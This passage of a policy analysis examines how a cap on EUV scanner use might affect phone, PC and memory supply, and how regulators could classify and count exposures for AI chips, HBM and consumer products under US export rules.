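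Phone makers have responded by raising prices, putting less memory in phones and withdrawing models that earn little, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). They are concentrating on fewer products and on their most important markets. Several contract phone manufacturers have cut capacity after Android brands reduced their orders.

Apple has been much better protected. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. Samsung and Apple's combined share of the phone market reached 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Omdia figures reported in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*. Apple would probably have a similar advantage under a cap, because its customers can pay more and it has close relationships with suppliers.

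Phone shipments fell much faster in the third quarter than in the second. IDC counted 255.3 million phones, 22% fewer than a year earlier. Omdia put the fall at 20%, compared with 6% in the previous quarter, and Counterpoint's *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (Singh, 2026) also put it at 20%.

The outlook for 2027 is less certain. IDC and Counterpoint agree on a fall of about 14% in 2026, but for 2027 IDC expects another 12.6% and Counterpoint only 6%. IDC's August report, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), forecast a bigger fall for 2026. In November, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 and cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. One likely reason is that some makers increased production in 2026 because they expected parts to be scarcer the next year.

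PC makers and shops had also stocked up early to avoid price rises, so they needed fewer PCs later. This makes the quarterly figures harder to interpret. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that shipments fell by 3.8% in the second quarter and 20.1% in the third. The forecast decline of 13.9% for the whole of 2026 is probably a better measure of the shortage's effect.

The research firm Gartner, which counts PCs somewhat differently, put the third-quarter fall at 22.4%. *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner blamed higher prices and manufacturers' decisions to put scarce parts into more expensive PCs. HP, which sells many PCs to price-sensitive buyers, shipped 30.9% fewer, while Apple shipped 7.1% fewer.

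SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026) reports that China exported 11% fewer PCs and tablets in April 2026 than a year earlier, at an average price 28% higher. IDC expects PC prices to rise by another 15.7% in 2027 and advises people who need a laptop to buy one during the 2026 holiday season, when some models with 16 gigabytes of memory still cost less than $500.

Most of the harm in this shortage therefore falls on people who can no longer afford a cheap phone. They may have to keep a failing phone or may never get a first smartphone, while buyers of expensive phones may only have to pay more or wait another year. These losses would probably be concentrated in poorer countries, where cheap phones matter most. Krueger's remark that consumer electronics had not improved much anyway leaves them out.

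### How little memory consumer devices can free

Fewer phones and PCs do leave more memory for AI, but less than one might expect. In March, Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM would become available if companies shipped fewer consumer devices in 2026:

| Cut in consumer device shipments | DRAM freed | Share of total DRAM demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11.1 billion gigabits | about 3% |
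| 25% | 27.7 billion gigabits | about 7% |
| 50% | 55.4 billion gigabits | about 14% |

These figures imply that consumer devices account for only about 28% of DRAM demand. Even halving their shipments would not free enough memory to satisfy AI companies for long.

Chiam and colleagues expected phone and PC shipments to fall by 10–15%. They thought this would do little to ease the shortage because Samsung, and probably the other memory makers, had already planned for it. IDC now expects phone and PC shipments each to fall by about 14% in 2026, which is within that range. On Chiam and colleagues' figures, a drop of that size would free DRAM equal to about 4% of demand. The true amount is probably smaller because cheap phones, which account for most of the decline, have less memory than other devices. Phone makers may make up some of the difference by putting less memory in each phone.

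Even a modest cut in DRAM output could greatly reduce the supply for consumer devices, because they use a fairly small share of all DRAM. If an EUV use cap reduced output by 10% and server and AI buyers took as much as before, consumer devices would lose more than a third of their memory supply. This is a pessimistic case because high prices would also make some server buyers cut back, but cloud companies' spending plans suggest that AI companies would not be the first to do so.

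### How an EUV shortage would differ

The 2026 shortage came from a surge in demand and a lack of cleanroom space, not a lack of scanners. Flash makers don't use EUV, yet IDC reports that flash prices rose 63% in the second quarter, compared with 47% for DRAM. An EUV cap would not directly limit flash production, so it would spare phone makers a repeat of one of their largest recent cost increases.

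A cap could also give memory makers a reason to keep producing older DRAM. In 2026, they have been moving factory space to server memory and cutting production of older types. According to 蘇, the supply of DRAM for televisions and home network equipment now depends heavily on Taiwanese manufacturers. If EUV scanners were the main constraint, rather than cleanroom space, a memory maker might have cleanrooms it couldn't equip for the newest DRAM. It could use them to make older DRAM with few or no EUV layers, which would suit many cheap phones.

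In other ways, an EUV cap could do more harm than this shortage. DRAM shipments grew slightly in 2026, so phone makers were competing for a larger total supply. A strict use cap would reduce the supply of the newest memory while demand was still growing. It would also affect advanced processors, which have been scarce in 2026 but have not risen in price nearly as much as memory.

A cap would also last until governments lifted it. High memory prices have already encouraged manufacturers to expand, and IDC expects meaningful relief in the second half of 2028, although AI companies and other server buyers will probably get the new capacity first. Under an EUV cap, manufacturers could still respond to high prices by upgrading old scanners and doing more multiple patterning on DUV machines, but they could not buy more EUV scanners than the cap allowed.

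The biggest difference from the 2026 shortage could be that governments limit AI chips as well as scanners, which would shrink the demand that caused the shortage. If AI companies bought half as much HBM, memory makers could use 2.5 to 3 million wafers a year to make 54 to 65 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM instead. That is about as much memory as halving the number of consumer devices would free. Prices might then fall even if ASML delivered no new scanners.

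### Why cars suffered in 2020 to 2022

The previous major chip shortage hit carmakers particularly hard. In the spring of 2020, they cancelled chip orders because they expected the pandemic to ruin sales, while people at home bought more laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered, fabs had already promised the capacity to other customers. Some carmakers parked almost finished vehicles while they waited for chips that normally cost a few dollars.

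Fabs made most of those chips on older processes without EUV, so an EUV cap would not have caused that shortage, and more EUV scanners would not have ended it. There is some evidence that carmakers have fared better in 2026. According to the *Chipbook*, combined car exports from China, the United States, Japan and South Korea were worth 10% more in March than a year earlier. But the number of cars may not have grown as much as their value, and China's exports alone grew by 53%, so the total is weak evidence about carmakers elsewhere.

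The earlier shortage also shows that the highest bidder doesn't always get the chips. A carmaker that can't sell a $30,000 car because it lacks a $5 controller can afford to pay a hundred times the normal price for that part. Carmakers still went without because fabs' production lines were already booked and new wafers took months to finish. If a use cap began suddenly, contracts and places in the queue might matter as much as price for the first year. This would favour companies that order early and in large quantities, such as Apple and Nvidia, over smaller phone makers.

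### Freezing the fleet or cutting its use

If non-AI demand stays roughly flat, freezing EUV use at its present level would not necessarily reduce the number of phones. Chiam and colleagues describe the phone and PC markets as saturated, with little room to sell more devices or put more chips in each one. But they expected demand for ordinary server memory to grow as companies replaced ageing machines, so non-AI demand as a whole may not be flat.

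A freeze would still hurt phone makers if AI companies kept expanding by taking EUV capacity from them. The table below uses the earlier estimate of 130 million EUV exposures in 2026, about 55 million of them for AI. In the rows where AI grows, it uses another 26 million exposures, enough for 13 more gigawatts of data centres a year.

| Total EUV use | AI demand | AI exposures | Exposures for everything else | Change for everything else |
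| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen at 130 million | Flat | 55 million | 75 million | None |
| Frozen at 130 million | Grows | 81 million | 49 million | −35% |
| Cut to 104 million | Flat | 55 million | 49 million | −35% |
| Cut to 104 million | Grows | 81 million | 23 million | −69% |

For phone and PC makers, a freeze during which AI grows by about half is therefore as bad as a one-fifth cut during which AI doesn't grow, though the cut would cause the damage sooner. The rows where AI grows assume that exposures can move freely to AI, but scanner time moves only slowly between logic and memory.

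The 2026 shortage suggests that competition from AI buyers is a serious risk even when supply is growing. DRAM shipments in the third quarter were about 4% higher than a year earlier, but phone shipments fell by at least 20%. A slowing economy and higher prices for other parts contributed, but IDC considers demand from AI data centres the main cause. To protect phones during a freeze, governments would probably have to limit AI chips or reserve capacity for other products.

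A freeze on deliveries alone would be milder because it would still allow upgrades. If upgrades let existing machines make a fifth more exposures, AI companies could have their extra 26 million exposures without taking any from phones or PCs. But AI companies might soon want more than that, and newer phone and PC chips would need more exposures too.

The starting date would matter too, because if governments gave each industry the share of exposures it used in 2027, they could prolong the effects of the present shortage. IDC forecasts that phone makers will sell a quarter fewer phones that year than in 2025, and the cap would then limit them to roughly the capacity they needed for those lower sales.

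## Whether memory for AI can be separated from ordinary memory

A cap that spared phones and PCs would have to protect their memory as well as their processors. Memory makers accounted for 51% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

Inspectors could tell HBM from ordinary DRAM fairly reliably, but that wouldn't separate all memory used for AI from other memory, because AI servers use ordinary DRAM too. An EUV cap also wouldn't limit all HBM, because Micron makes its HBM4 without EUV.

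### How DRAM becomes HBM

A DRAM die stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Most of the die is a dense grid of these cells, and the circuits around the grid read and write them. HBM makers use EUV mainly for those circuits and for logic, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

Manufacturers begin making the dies in HBM much as they make ordinary DRAM, on mostly the same machines. But the design of HBM dies leaves room for thousands of through-silicon vias, vertical connections that pass through the die. To make them, the manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into the wafer and fills them with metal, usually after building the transistors and before adding the upper layers of wiring. It then thins the wafer from the back until the vias are exposed.

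The memory maker then stacks 8 or 12 of these dies on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the stack and the accelerator. It sells the stack as a tested unit, which a packaging company mounts beside the accelerator.

HBM is built this way for speed. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has 1,024 data lines and delivers about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Siemens (2026). Micron estimates that an ordinary circuit board has room for only about 384 data lines per processor, so memory chips soldered to the board can't match that speed. HBM4 is more than twice as fast as HBM3E, at over 2.8 terabytes a second.

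### When a wafer becomes recognisable as HBM

HBM dies have their own masks, so a memory maker knows before the first exposure what a wafer will become. If inspectors trusted the fab's mask records, they could count each EUV exposure as HBM or ordinary memory as soon as it happened.

Inspectors who relied on the wafer would have to wait until the vias are made. By then, the scanner would probably have made most of the EUV exposures, because the finest patterns are usually in the lower layers. Inspectors who looked only at finished accelerators would wait much longer. Epoch AI assumes an accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before sale, and the memory maker has to finish the HBM before that.

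This delay could weaken a cap with a yearly limit. A company could start too many HBM wafers in the autumn, and inspectors might not find out until the next year, after the exposures had been made.

Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies to declare each wafer's product at the start, then checking some of the wafers after the via step. If a wafer declared as laptop memory had thousands of vias, that would be clear evidence of cheating. Inspectors could also compare declared wafers with sales. Every 12-high stack needs 12 working DRAM dies, so a company that sold more stacks than its declared HBM wafers could supply would have to explain the difference.

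### HBM made without EUV

Micron's 1-beta process, the fifth generation of what the industry calls 10-nanometre-class DRAM, doesn't use EUV, according to Micron and All About Circuits. Micron says it used multiple patterning and immersion lithography, an advanced form of DUV, instead. The next generation, 1-gamma, is Micron's first production DRAM to use EUV, according to TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*.

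Micron moved its ordinary memory to 1-gamma before its HBM. The first 1-gamma samples it shipped, in February 2025, were DDR5, the standard memory for new PCs and servers (Micron, 2025). But Converge Digest reported in June 2026 that Micron was making HBM4 on 1-beta.

| Micron product | DRAM process | EUV in the DRAM dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM3E | 1-beta or older | None |
| HBM4 | 1-beta | None |
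| Newest DDR5 | 1-gamma | Yes |
| HBM4E, planned for 2027 | 1-gamma | Yes |

The HBM3E row is an inference. AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* described Micron's HBM3E, under its earlier name, before Micron had shipped any 1-gamma memory, and Micron is unlikely to have since moved it to a newer process than the one used for HBM4.

Mujtaba lists Micron among the companies that rely on EUV for HBM3E and HBM4, but Micron's own description of its 1-beta process conflicts with this and is better evidence. Micron's HBM4 is probably made without any EUV, because Micron also makes the base die in-house and did not use EUV in production before 1-gamma.

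Nvidia uses this memory in its newest accelerators. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in March 2026 and was increasing output about twice as fast as it had for 12-high HBM3E. A cap could still limit the number of accelerators, because the Rubin processor needs EUV, but it would not directly limit Micron's supply of memory for them.

At Micron, an EUV cap could therefore have almost the opposite of its intended effect, because it would restrict the newest DDR5 for laptops but not HBM4. If EUV time were scarce enough, Micron might even have a reason to make more HBM4 and less of its newest DDR5.

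The cap would probably fall harder on Samsung and SK Hynix than on Micron, because they already used EUV for DRAM when Micron introduced 1-beta in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Unveils 1β (1-beta) DRAM Process Node, LPDDR5X-8500 Memory*. The size of the difference depends on how many EUV layers their HBM dies have. ASML's average of five exposures for DRAM is only a rough guide, because a company may make HBM on an older process than its newest DDR5, as Micron does. Still, if Nvidia responded to a cap by ordering more HBM from Micron, the South Korean government would have reason to object.

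Micron had roughly 21% to 25% of the HBM market in mid-2025, based on figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI reports that Micron earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in the quarter from June to August 2025, and estimates that the whole market was worth $7.9 billion and $9.5 billion in the two calendar quarters that overlap with this period.

If that share still held in 2026, and all of Micron's HBM avoided EUV, the earlier estimate of AI's EUV use would be about 5 million exposures too high. AI's share would be about 40% instead of 42%.

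Micron's plan to use 1-gamma for HBM4E would narrow this gap in 2027. A cap might lead Micron to stay on 1-beta for longer, although it would then get less memory from each wafer. Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry's Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules* reports that Micron will partner with TSMC for HBM4E, presumably on the base die, since TSMC makes logic and not DRAM. If TSMC made the base die on an advanced process, HBM4E would also need some of the EUV scanner time that phone processors use.

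Phone makers could benefit from 1-beta as well. Micron introduced the process with LPDDR5X, the low-power memory used in recent phones, so a company can make good phone memory without EUV. Other memory makers would need time to develop such a process or return to an older one.

### Why one gigabyte of HBM displaces three or four

Chiam and colleagues expect HBM's wafer use per gigabyte to rise from about three times that of ordinary DRAM to nearly four times with HBM4, and further with HBM4E. Micron puts the ratio above three and expects it to rise with each generation, according to S&P Global.

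The ratio depends on how much space each bit takes and how many finished products work:

wafer ratio = (HBM die area per bit ÷ ordinary die area per bit) × (ordinary yield ÷ HBM yield)

HBM dies need space for vias and for the circuits that serve their many data lines, so each wafer holds fewer bits. Stacking wastes more dies, because one bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack. In an example with invented numbers, each die has a 97% chance of surviving thinning and stacking, so 78% of 8-high stacks work but only 69% of 12-high stacks do. If HBM also takes twice the area per bit and ordinary DRAM has no comparable losses, HBM needs about 2.6 times as much wafer area per working bit as ordinary DRAM in 8-high stacks, and about 2.9 times as much in 12-high stacks.

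Taller stacks may therefore explain part of the increase. Chiam and colleagues report that Google's TPU v8AX and Amazon's Trainium3 use 12-high stacks, up from 8-high stacks in their predecessors. Nvidia is also asking for HBM4 that runs at about 11 gigabits a second on each data line, a speed that manufacturers find hard to reach with acceptable yields.

Making HBM for AI chips quickly reduces the supply of memory for other buyers. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary DRAM wafer holds about 2,700 gigabytes. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

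| | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM from one wafer | 900 GB | 675 GB |
| Ordinary DRAM displaced by one Rubin's HBM | 864 GB | 1,152 GB |
| Number of 12 GB phones that could have used it | 72 | 96 |
| Net loss in the world's memory supply | 576 GB | 864 GB |

The HBM for a million extra Rubins would displace enough ordinary DRAM for 72 to 96 million phones. A limit on HBM would free capacity for ordinary DRAM, which makes HBM an attractive target for a government that wants to both limit AI and help phone makers.

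### How American export rules define HBM

Governments wouldn't have to invent a definition of HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a US Commerce Department rule aimed mainly at China, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre:

bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack ÷ its area

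The bureau used density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers use a larger number of smaller stacks. The rule also covers memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standards. That could matter soon because Micron expects to offer customised versions of HBM4E after the standard one.

The threshold leaves a wide gap between HBM and other memory. The table compares typical products. Their areas are assumed round figures, as are the numbers of data lines for the non-HBM products.

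| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Bandwidth density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDR5 chip for a PC | 6.4 | 80 | 0.08 |
| LPDDR5X package for a phone | 68 | 170 | 0.4 |
| Fast GDDR7 chip for a graphics card | 160 | 170 | 0.9 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,200 | 120 | 10 |
| HBM4 stack | 2,800 | 140 | 20 |

Even a very fast graphics memory chip would have to double its density to reach the threshold, while HBM3E exceeds it five times over. The bureau said that every HBM stack then in production was above the threshold. It also acknowledged that some of this memory may go into consumer electronics that pose no concern for advanced AI, so a cap might need a small exemption.

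The rule doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Other rules then cover the whole chip. A cap would similarly have to count HBM either before packaging or as part of the accelerator, to avoid counting it twice.

An exception in the rule offers a model for tracking HBM. Certain companies may send stacks with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants in restricted countries, provided they track what they send and what comes back. They must resolve any discrepancies or report them to the bureau. Inspectors could use similar records to check how much HBM each accelerator maker receives.

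But bandwidth density describes a finished stack, and a limit on EUV use needs a test that works inside the fab. The bureau has had more trouble with that. It regulates the supply of equipment to fabs in China that make advanced DRAM, and it has changed the definition twice:

| Date | DRAM counts as advanced if it has |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| December 2024 | a cell area under 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre |
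| January 2025 | a cell area under 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vias per die |

Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features. Under the first definition, a fab could fit more memory into the same area without crossing the threshold by using more compact cells or stacking its dies. The bureau took its December 2024 thresholds from an industry roadmap, but real 18-nanometre DRAM had larger cells and a lower density than the roadmap's theoretical model, so those thresholds missed some of the fabs they were meant to cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained this when it corrected the figures six weeks later. It also fixed a note that measured density in gigabytes instead of gigabits, an eightfold difference.

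The cell area and density tests do little to protect laptop memory, because DRAM that meets any one of the tests counts as advanced, whatever its purpose. In the naming scheme Hertz (2021) describes, the first 10-nanometre-class generation had a half-pitch of 17 to 19 nanometres, and every later generation is finer. A definition meant to match 18 nanometres therefore covers most of the DRAM in recent phones and PCs.

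The via count is much more useful. The bureau's presentation *Updates on Semiconductor Controls* says the bureau needed another measure to distinguish HBM2, an older generation, from other products. Some high-capacity server memory also has vias, but far fewer. The count includes vias the manufacturer hasn't yet filled with metal, so an inspector could apply the test as soon as the holes exist.

HBM makers would find it hard to stay under 3,000 connections. At 11 gigabits a second per line, HBM4 needs about 2,000 data lines to reach its total bandwidth, plus many other connections for power and control.

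Governments could also limit the equipment that makes the vias. The 2024 rule restricts exports to China of machines that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, and of certain machines that expose the vias from the back of the wafer. A cap on such machines would restrict HBM without affecting most phone and laptop memory. It would also cover Micron's HBM4, which an EUV cap would not. But manufacturers also use vias in other products, such as camera sensors, and more than one company makes the equipment, so this cap would be less simple than a limit on ASML.

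### The ordinary DRAM in AI servers

The main objection to limiting only HBM is that AI servers also need ordinary DRAM for their CPUs. Micron notes that HBM4 doesn't replace this DRAM. With 1,536 gigabytes for each of its 36 CPUs, one Nvidia Vera Rubin rack has about 55,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 4,600 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Memory makers already earn a lot from these sales. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) puts its combined revenue from HBM, high-capacity server modules and low-power server DRAM at $10 billion for the year, more than five times the previous year's. That was over a quarter of Micron's total revenue.

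This gap is less serious for limiting AI computing power than it looks, because ordinary DRAM is a poor substitute for HBM. A processor with 384 data lines could connect to 12 graphics memory chips, each using 32 lines and delivering 160 gigabytes a second, for a total of about 1.9 terabytes a second. A Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory requires eight 36-gigabyte HBM4 stacks, which together deliver about 22 terabytes a second. The extra DRAM might help in other ways, but it wouldn't let AI companies build many more Rubins.

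Some AI work needs less bandwidth, however, and a strict limit on HBM would encourage designers to build accelerators that use other memory. HBM is also expensive. SemiAnalysis has put its cost per gigabyte at three or more times that of DDR5, though the 2026 shortage has narrowed that difference. A government that limited only HBM would have to watch for new designs that avoid it.

The gap matters more for protecting phones and PCs. Suppose governments limited HBM so that AI companies could build only 10 gigawatts of Rubin data centres a year, and reserved EUV capacity for all other DRAM. At about 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt, with one CPU for every two Rubins, those data centres would still need 2.7 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, all of it made with the reserved capacity. That is enough for 224 million phones with 12 gigabytes each.

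Ordinary DRAM may become a smaller part of AI's memory. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next version, to have about four times as much HBM in each accelerator. If each CPU still served two accelerators and had the same amount of memory, ordinary DRAM's share of the wafers for the system's memory would fall from 40–47% to less than 20%. But Chiam and colleagues also expect AI companies to use more CPUs for each accelerator, partly to prepare data and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

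Governments could count the ordinary DRAM sold with each accelerator towards AI's share, since Nvidia's system designs show how much there is. Servers without accelerators would be much harder to classify. A server that prepares data for AI training may have the same processors and memory as one that runs a bank's website, and its owner can switch it from one job to the other.

It would therefore be safer to reserve memory for phones and PCs by buyer than by type. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could set aside some DRAM for phone and PC makers, and inspectors could compare the amount each maker bought with the number of devices it shipped. A phone maker that bought enough memory for 100 million phones and shipped only 60 million would have to show where the rest of the memory went.

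## Whether EUV use can be counted product by product

To exempt phone and PC processors from a cap, governments would need to know what each EUV exposure was for. Fabs already keep most of this information, but they may not know how a customer will use the finished chip.

Nobody seems to have published a scheme for counting EUV exposures by product. Of the eight enforcement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include fab inspections, but none includes a count of exposures. The closest idea is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which suggests putting instruments on chipmaking machines, or on their power systems, to catch fabs that under-report production. These instruments would measure how much a fab makes, but not which chips it makes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes on-site inspections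 to establish the quantity and nature of the chips.

### Counting by mask

The mask in a scanner normally identifies the chip being printed. The fab already has to track which mask is in use, because a wrong one would ruin the wafers. Wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes of up to 25, and the fab's control software controls which box the scanner opens, which mask it loads and which recipe it follows.

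SEMI, the trade association, publishes standards for these messages. E90 covers tracking individual wafers through a machine, and E109 covers masks and the pods that hold them. Neither covers what the chip is for, so a government would have to add that.

It could require a fab to register every EUV mask before first using it, along with the design it belongs to and a product class, such as phone processor or AI accelerator. The scanner's log would then supply the number of wafers exposed with each mask:

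exposures for a class = sum of the wafers exposed with each mask in that class

The amount of data would be modest. At 25 wafers to a box, the estimated 130 million EUV exposures in 2026 would produce about 5.2 million entries, or 14,000 a day worldwide. Registering the masks would also be manageable. If each of the 45 customers at TSMC's Fab 18 had ten designs in production, and each design used 20 EUV masks, the fab would have 9,000 masks to register, plus any copies.

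### An example with two chips

Suppose in one month a fab makes 10,000 wafers of a phone processor and 5,000 of an accelerator on the same 3-nanometre lines. Each chip has 20 EUV layers. These numbers are invented, except for the 20 layers. Some exposures go wrong, for instance because the pattern lands slightly out of place, and the fab strips off the photoresist and prints the layer again. It also prints test patterns to check its scanners.

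| | Wafers | First exposures | Repeats (2%) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone processor | 10,000 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 204,000 |
| Accelerator | 5,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 102,000 |
| Test patterns | – | 6,000 | – | 6,000 |
| All | | 306,000 | 6,000 | 312,000 |

The accelerator accounts for about a third of the month's EUV use. Under a cap of 90,000 exposures a month for AI chips, the fab would have had to stop making accelerators after about 4,400 wafers, and the phone processor would not have been affected. Scanners also log when each job starts and ends, so a government could count minutes instead of exposures if some layers needed much more light than others.

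Inspectors could check the phone entry against deliveries. At 500 working processors a wafer, the phone maker should receive about 5 million. If it received only 4 million, the fab might have entered 2,000 accelerator wafers as phone wafers, or the yield might have fallen from 80% to 64%, which can happen with a new design. Inspectors would need the fab's test results to tell these apart. Without them, checking deliveries would detect large false entries more reliably than small ones.

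### Exposures that belong to no single product

Companies testing new designs often share a mask to split the cost. The ledger could assign each design a share of the exposures in proportion to its area on the mask. Any error would hardly matter, since fabs make very few of these wafers.

Test exposures need more care, because exempting 3% of the world's EUV use as testing would free up 3.9 million exposures a year, roughly the EUV time needed to make the chips for two gigawatts of AI data centres. A government could set a low limit on test exposures and count any exposure made with an accelerator's masks as accelerator production, even if the fab called it a test.

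Chiplets, the small dies that a company combines in one package, are a bigger problem because some designs go into very different products. AMD uses the same processor chiplet in desktop PCs and in servers. The masks are identical, and AMD can decide where a die goes after the fab has finished it. Even a chiplet in a server processor may or may not be used for AI.

One solution is to divide the exposures for chiplets shared between PCs and servers according to the company's sales in the previous year. This is simple, but the sales figures would be out of date, especially when AI companies are buying more server processors every quarter. Regulators could instead count every shared chiplet as an AI chip at first and give the allowance back when the company shows that it sold the chiplet in a PC. If 1,000 wafers took 20,000 exposures and 70% of the dies ended up in PCs, the company would get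 14,000 exposures back.

Refunds would give companies a reason to keep good records, but they would also tie up their allowance for the months between printing a wafer and selling the PC. A large company could plan for that, but a small one might have to delay its next order.

### Who decides what a chip is

A chip's designer knows the most about it and has the most to gain from misclassifying it, but inspectors wouldn't have to rely on the designer's account. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how to enforce a ban on research into better AI chips, notes that the few companies able to make cutting-edge chips can see much of each design. Engineers can infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking the finished chip apart.

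The simplest measure is the number of transistors. A fab can estimate it without the designer's help by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that fit in a square millimetre at that node. At a round figure of 200 million per square millimetre, a 100-square-millimetre phone processor has 20 billion transistors and an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die has 160 billion.

Some PC processors fall inside that wide gap. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A limit low enough to cover the H100 would also cover the M3 Max.

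Inspectors could also look for connections to HBM, which an engineer can find in the layout. The M3 Max has none. But this test fails if inspectors consider each die separately. AMD's MI300X accelerator has eight fairly small compute dies on top of base dies, and the connections to HBM are in the base dies. If inspectors looked only at size and memory connections, they could mistake one of the compute dies for a consumer chip.

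The class therefore has to depend on the whole package. Designers would need to declare which dies go together, and inspectors to check some of the finished products. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest a check of this kind, in which inspectors compare designs with randomly chosen finished chips. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for claims about chip production. Engineers who have spent a year on an accelerator would probably know that it isn't a phone chip, so they could report a false declaration.

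### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

A fab can be very wrong about its own customer. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made an essential compute chiplet in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators. John Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, summarised the case in an August letter to the US Commerce Department.

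According to the letter, the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei, though in 2024 Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

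If each wafer cost about $10,000, the order was for about 50,000 wafers. TSMC presumably counted them correctly. A ledger of masks would have listed the masks under Sophgo's name and recorded the correct number of exposures for each.

Naming the wrong company matters less for a cap on AI chips than it did for the export ban. A large AI die counts against the AI allowance whether it belongs to Sophgo or Huawei, so an inspector who classified the design correctly would still have reached the right total. The case is therefore weaker evidence against product-by-product counting than it first seems.

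But it is strong evidence against relying on customers' descriptions. Moolenaar writes that before 2025, Chinese companies could simply lie to chipmakers about a chip's specifications and its final user. TSMC had the layouts, but an outside laboratory found the match, using a finished product. By then TSMC had been making the dies for months. Under a yearly cap, a fab could exceed its limit well before a laboratory found out.

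### The American presumption about advanced chips

The US government responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, the rule applies to companies that use lithography and other steps to create circuits on wafers, and to companies that package and test chips for others.

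Under the rule, these companies must presume that any logic chip made at the 16- or 14-nanometre node or below is a restricted AI chip. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), they must also presume that the chip is for data centres. The rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption, but the bureau closed two to many designers in November 2026. The table follows 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

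| Way to overcome the presumption | January 2025 | Designers in affected countries since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US government has approved or authorised the designer | Open | Open |
| The fab checks the chip itself | Open | Closed |
| An approved company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the basic limit) | Open | Closed |

The affected designers are those that are located, or have a parent company, in countries of concern such as China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

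The transistor test applies to the final chip, so a company can't pass by dividing a large chip into small dies and packaging them together. The test also requires a reliable company to do the packaging. The US government had approved 24 companies for this, six of them South Korean. Most users of the technical checks were smaller designers without approved status of their own.

For over a year, it was unclear whether the foundry rule still applied. In May 2025, the bureau announced that it would not enforce a separate rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the worldwide licence requirement for these chips. In his letter, Moolenaar asked the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. He added that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it.

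The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) resolved most of the doubt. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome, so as of December 2026 the foundry rule is in force in a stricter form. The foundry rule could still change, because the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

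An earlier deadline applies to designers from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied countries, who can use a temporary authorised status while they apply for full approval. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, told S&P Global that this preserved the status quo for allied designers.

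### Phone chips caught by the stricter rule

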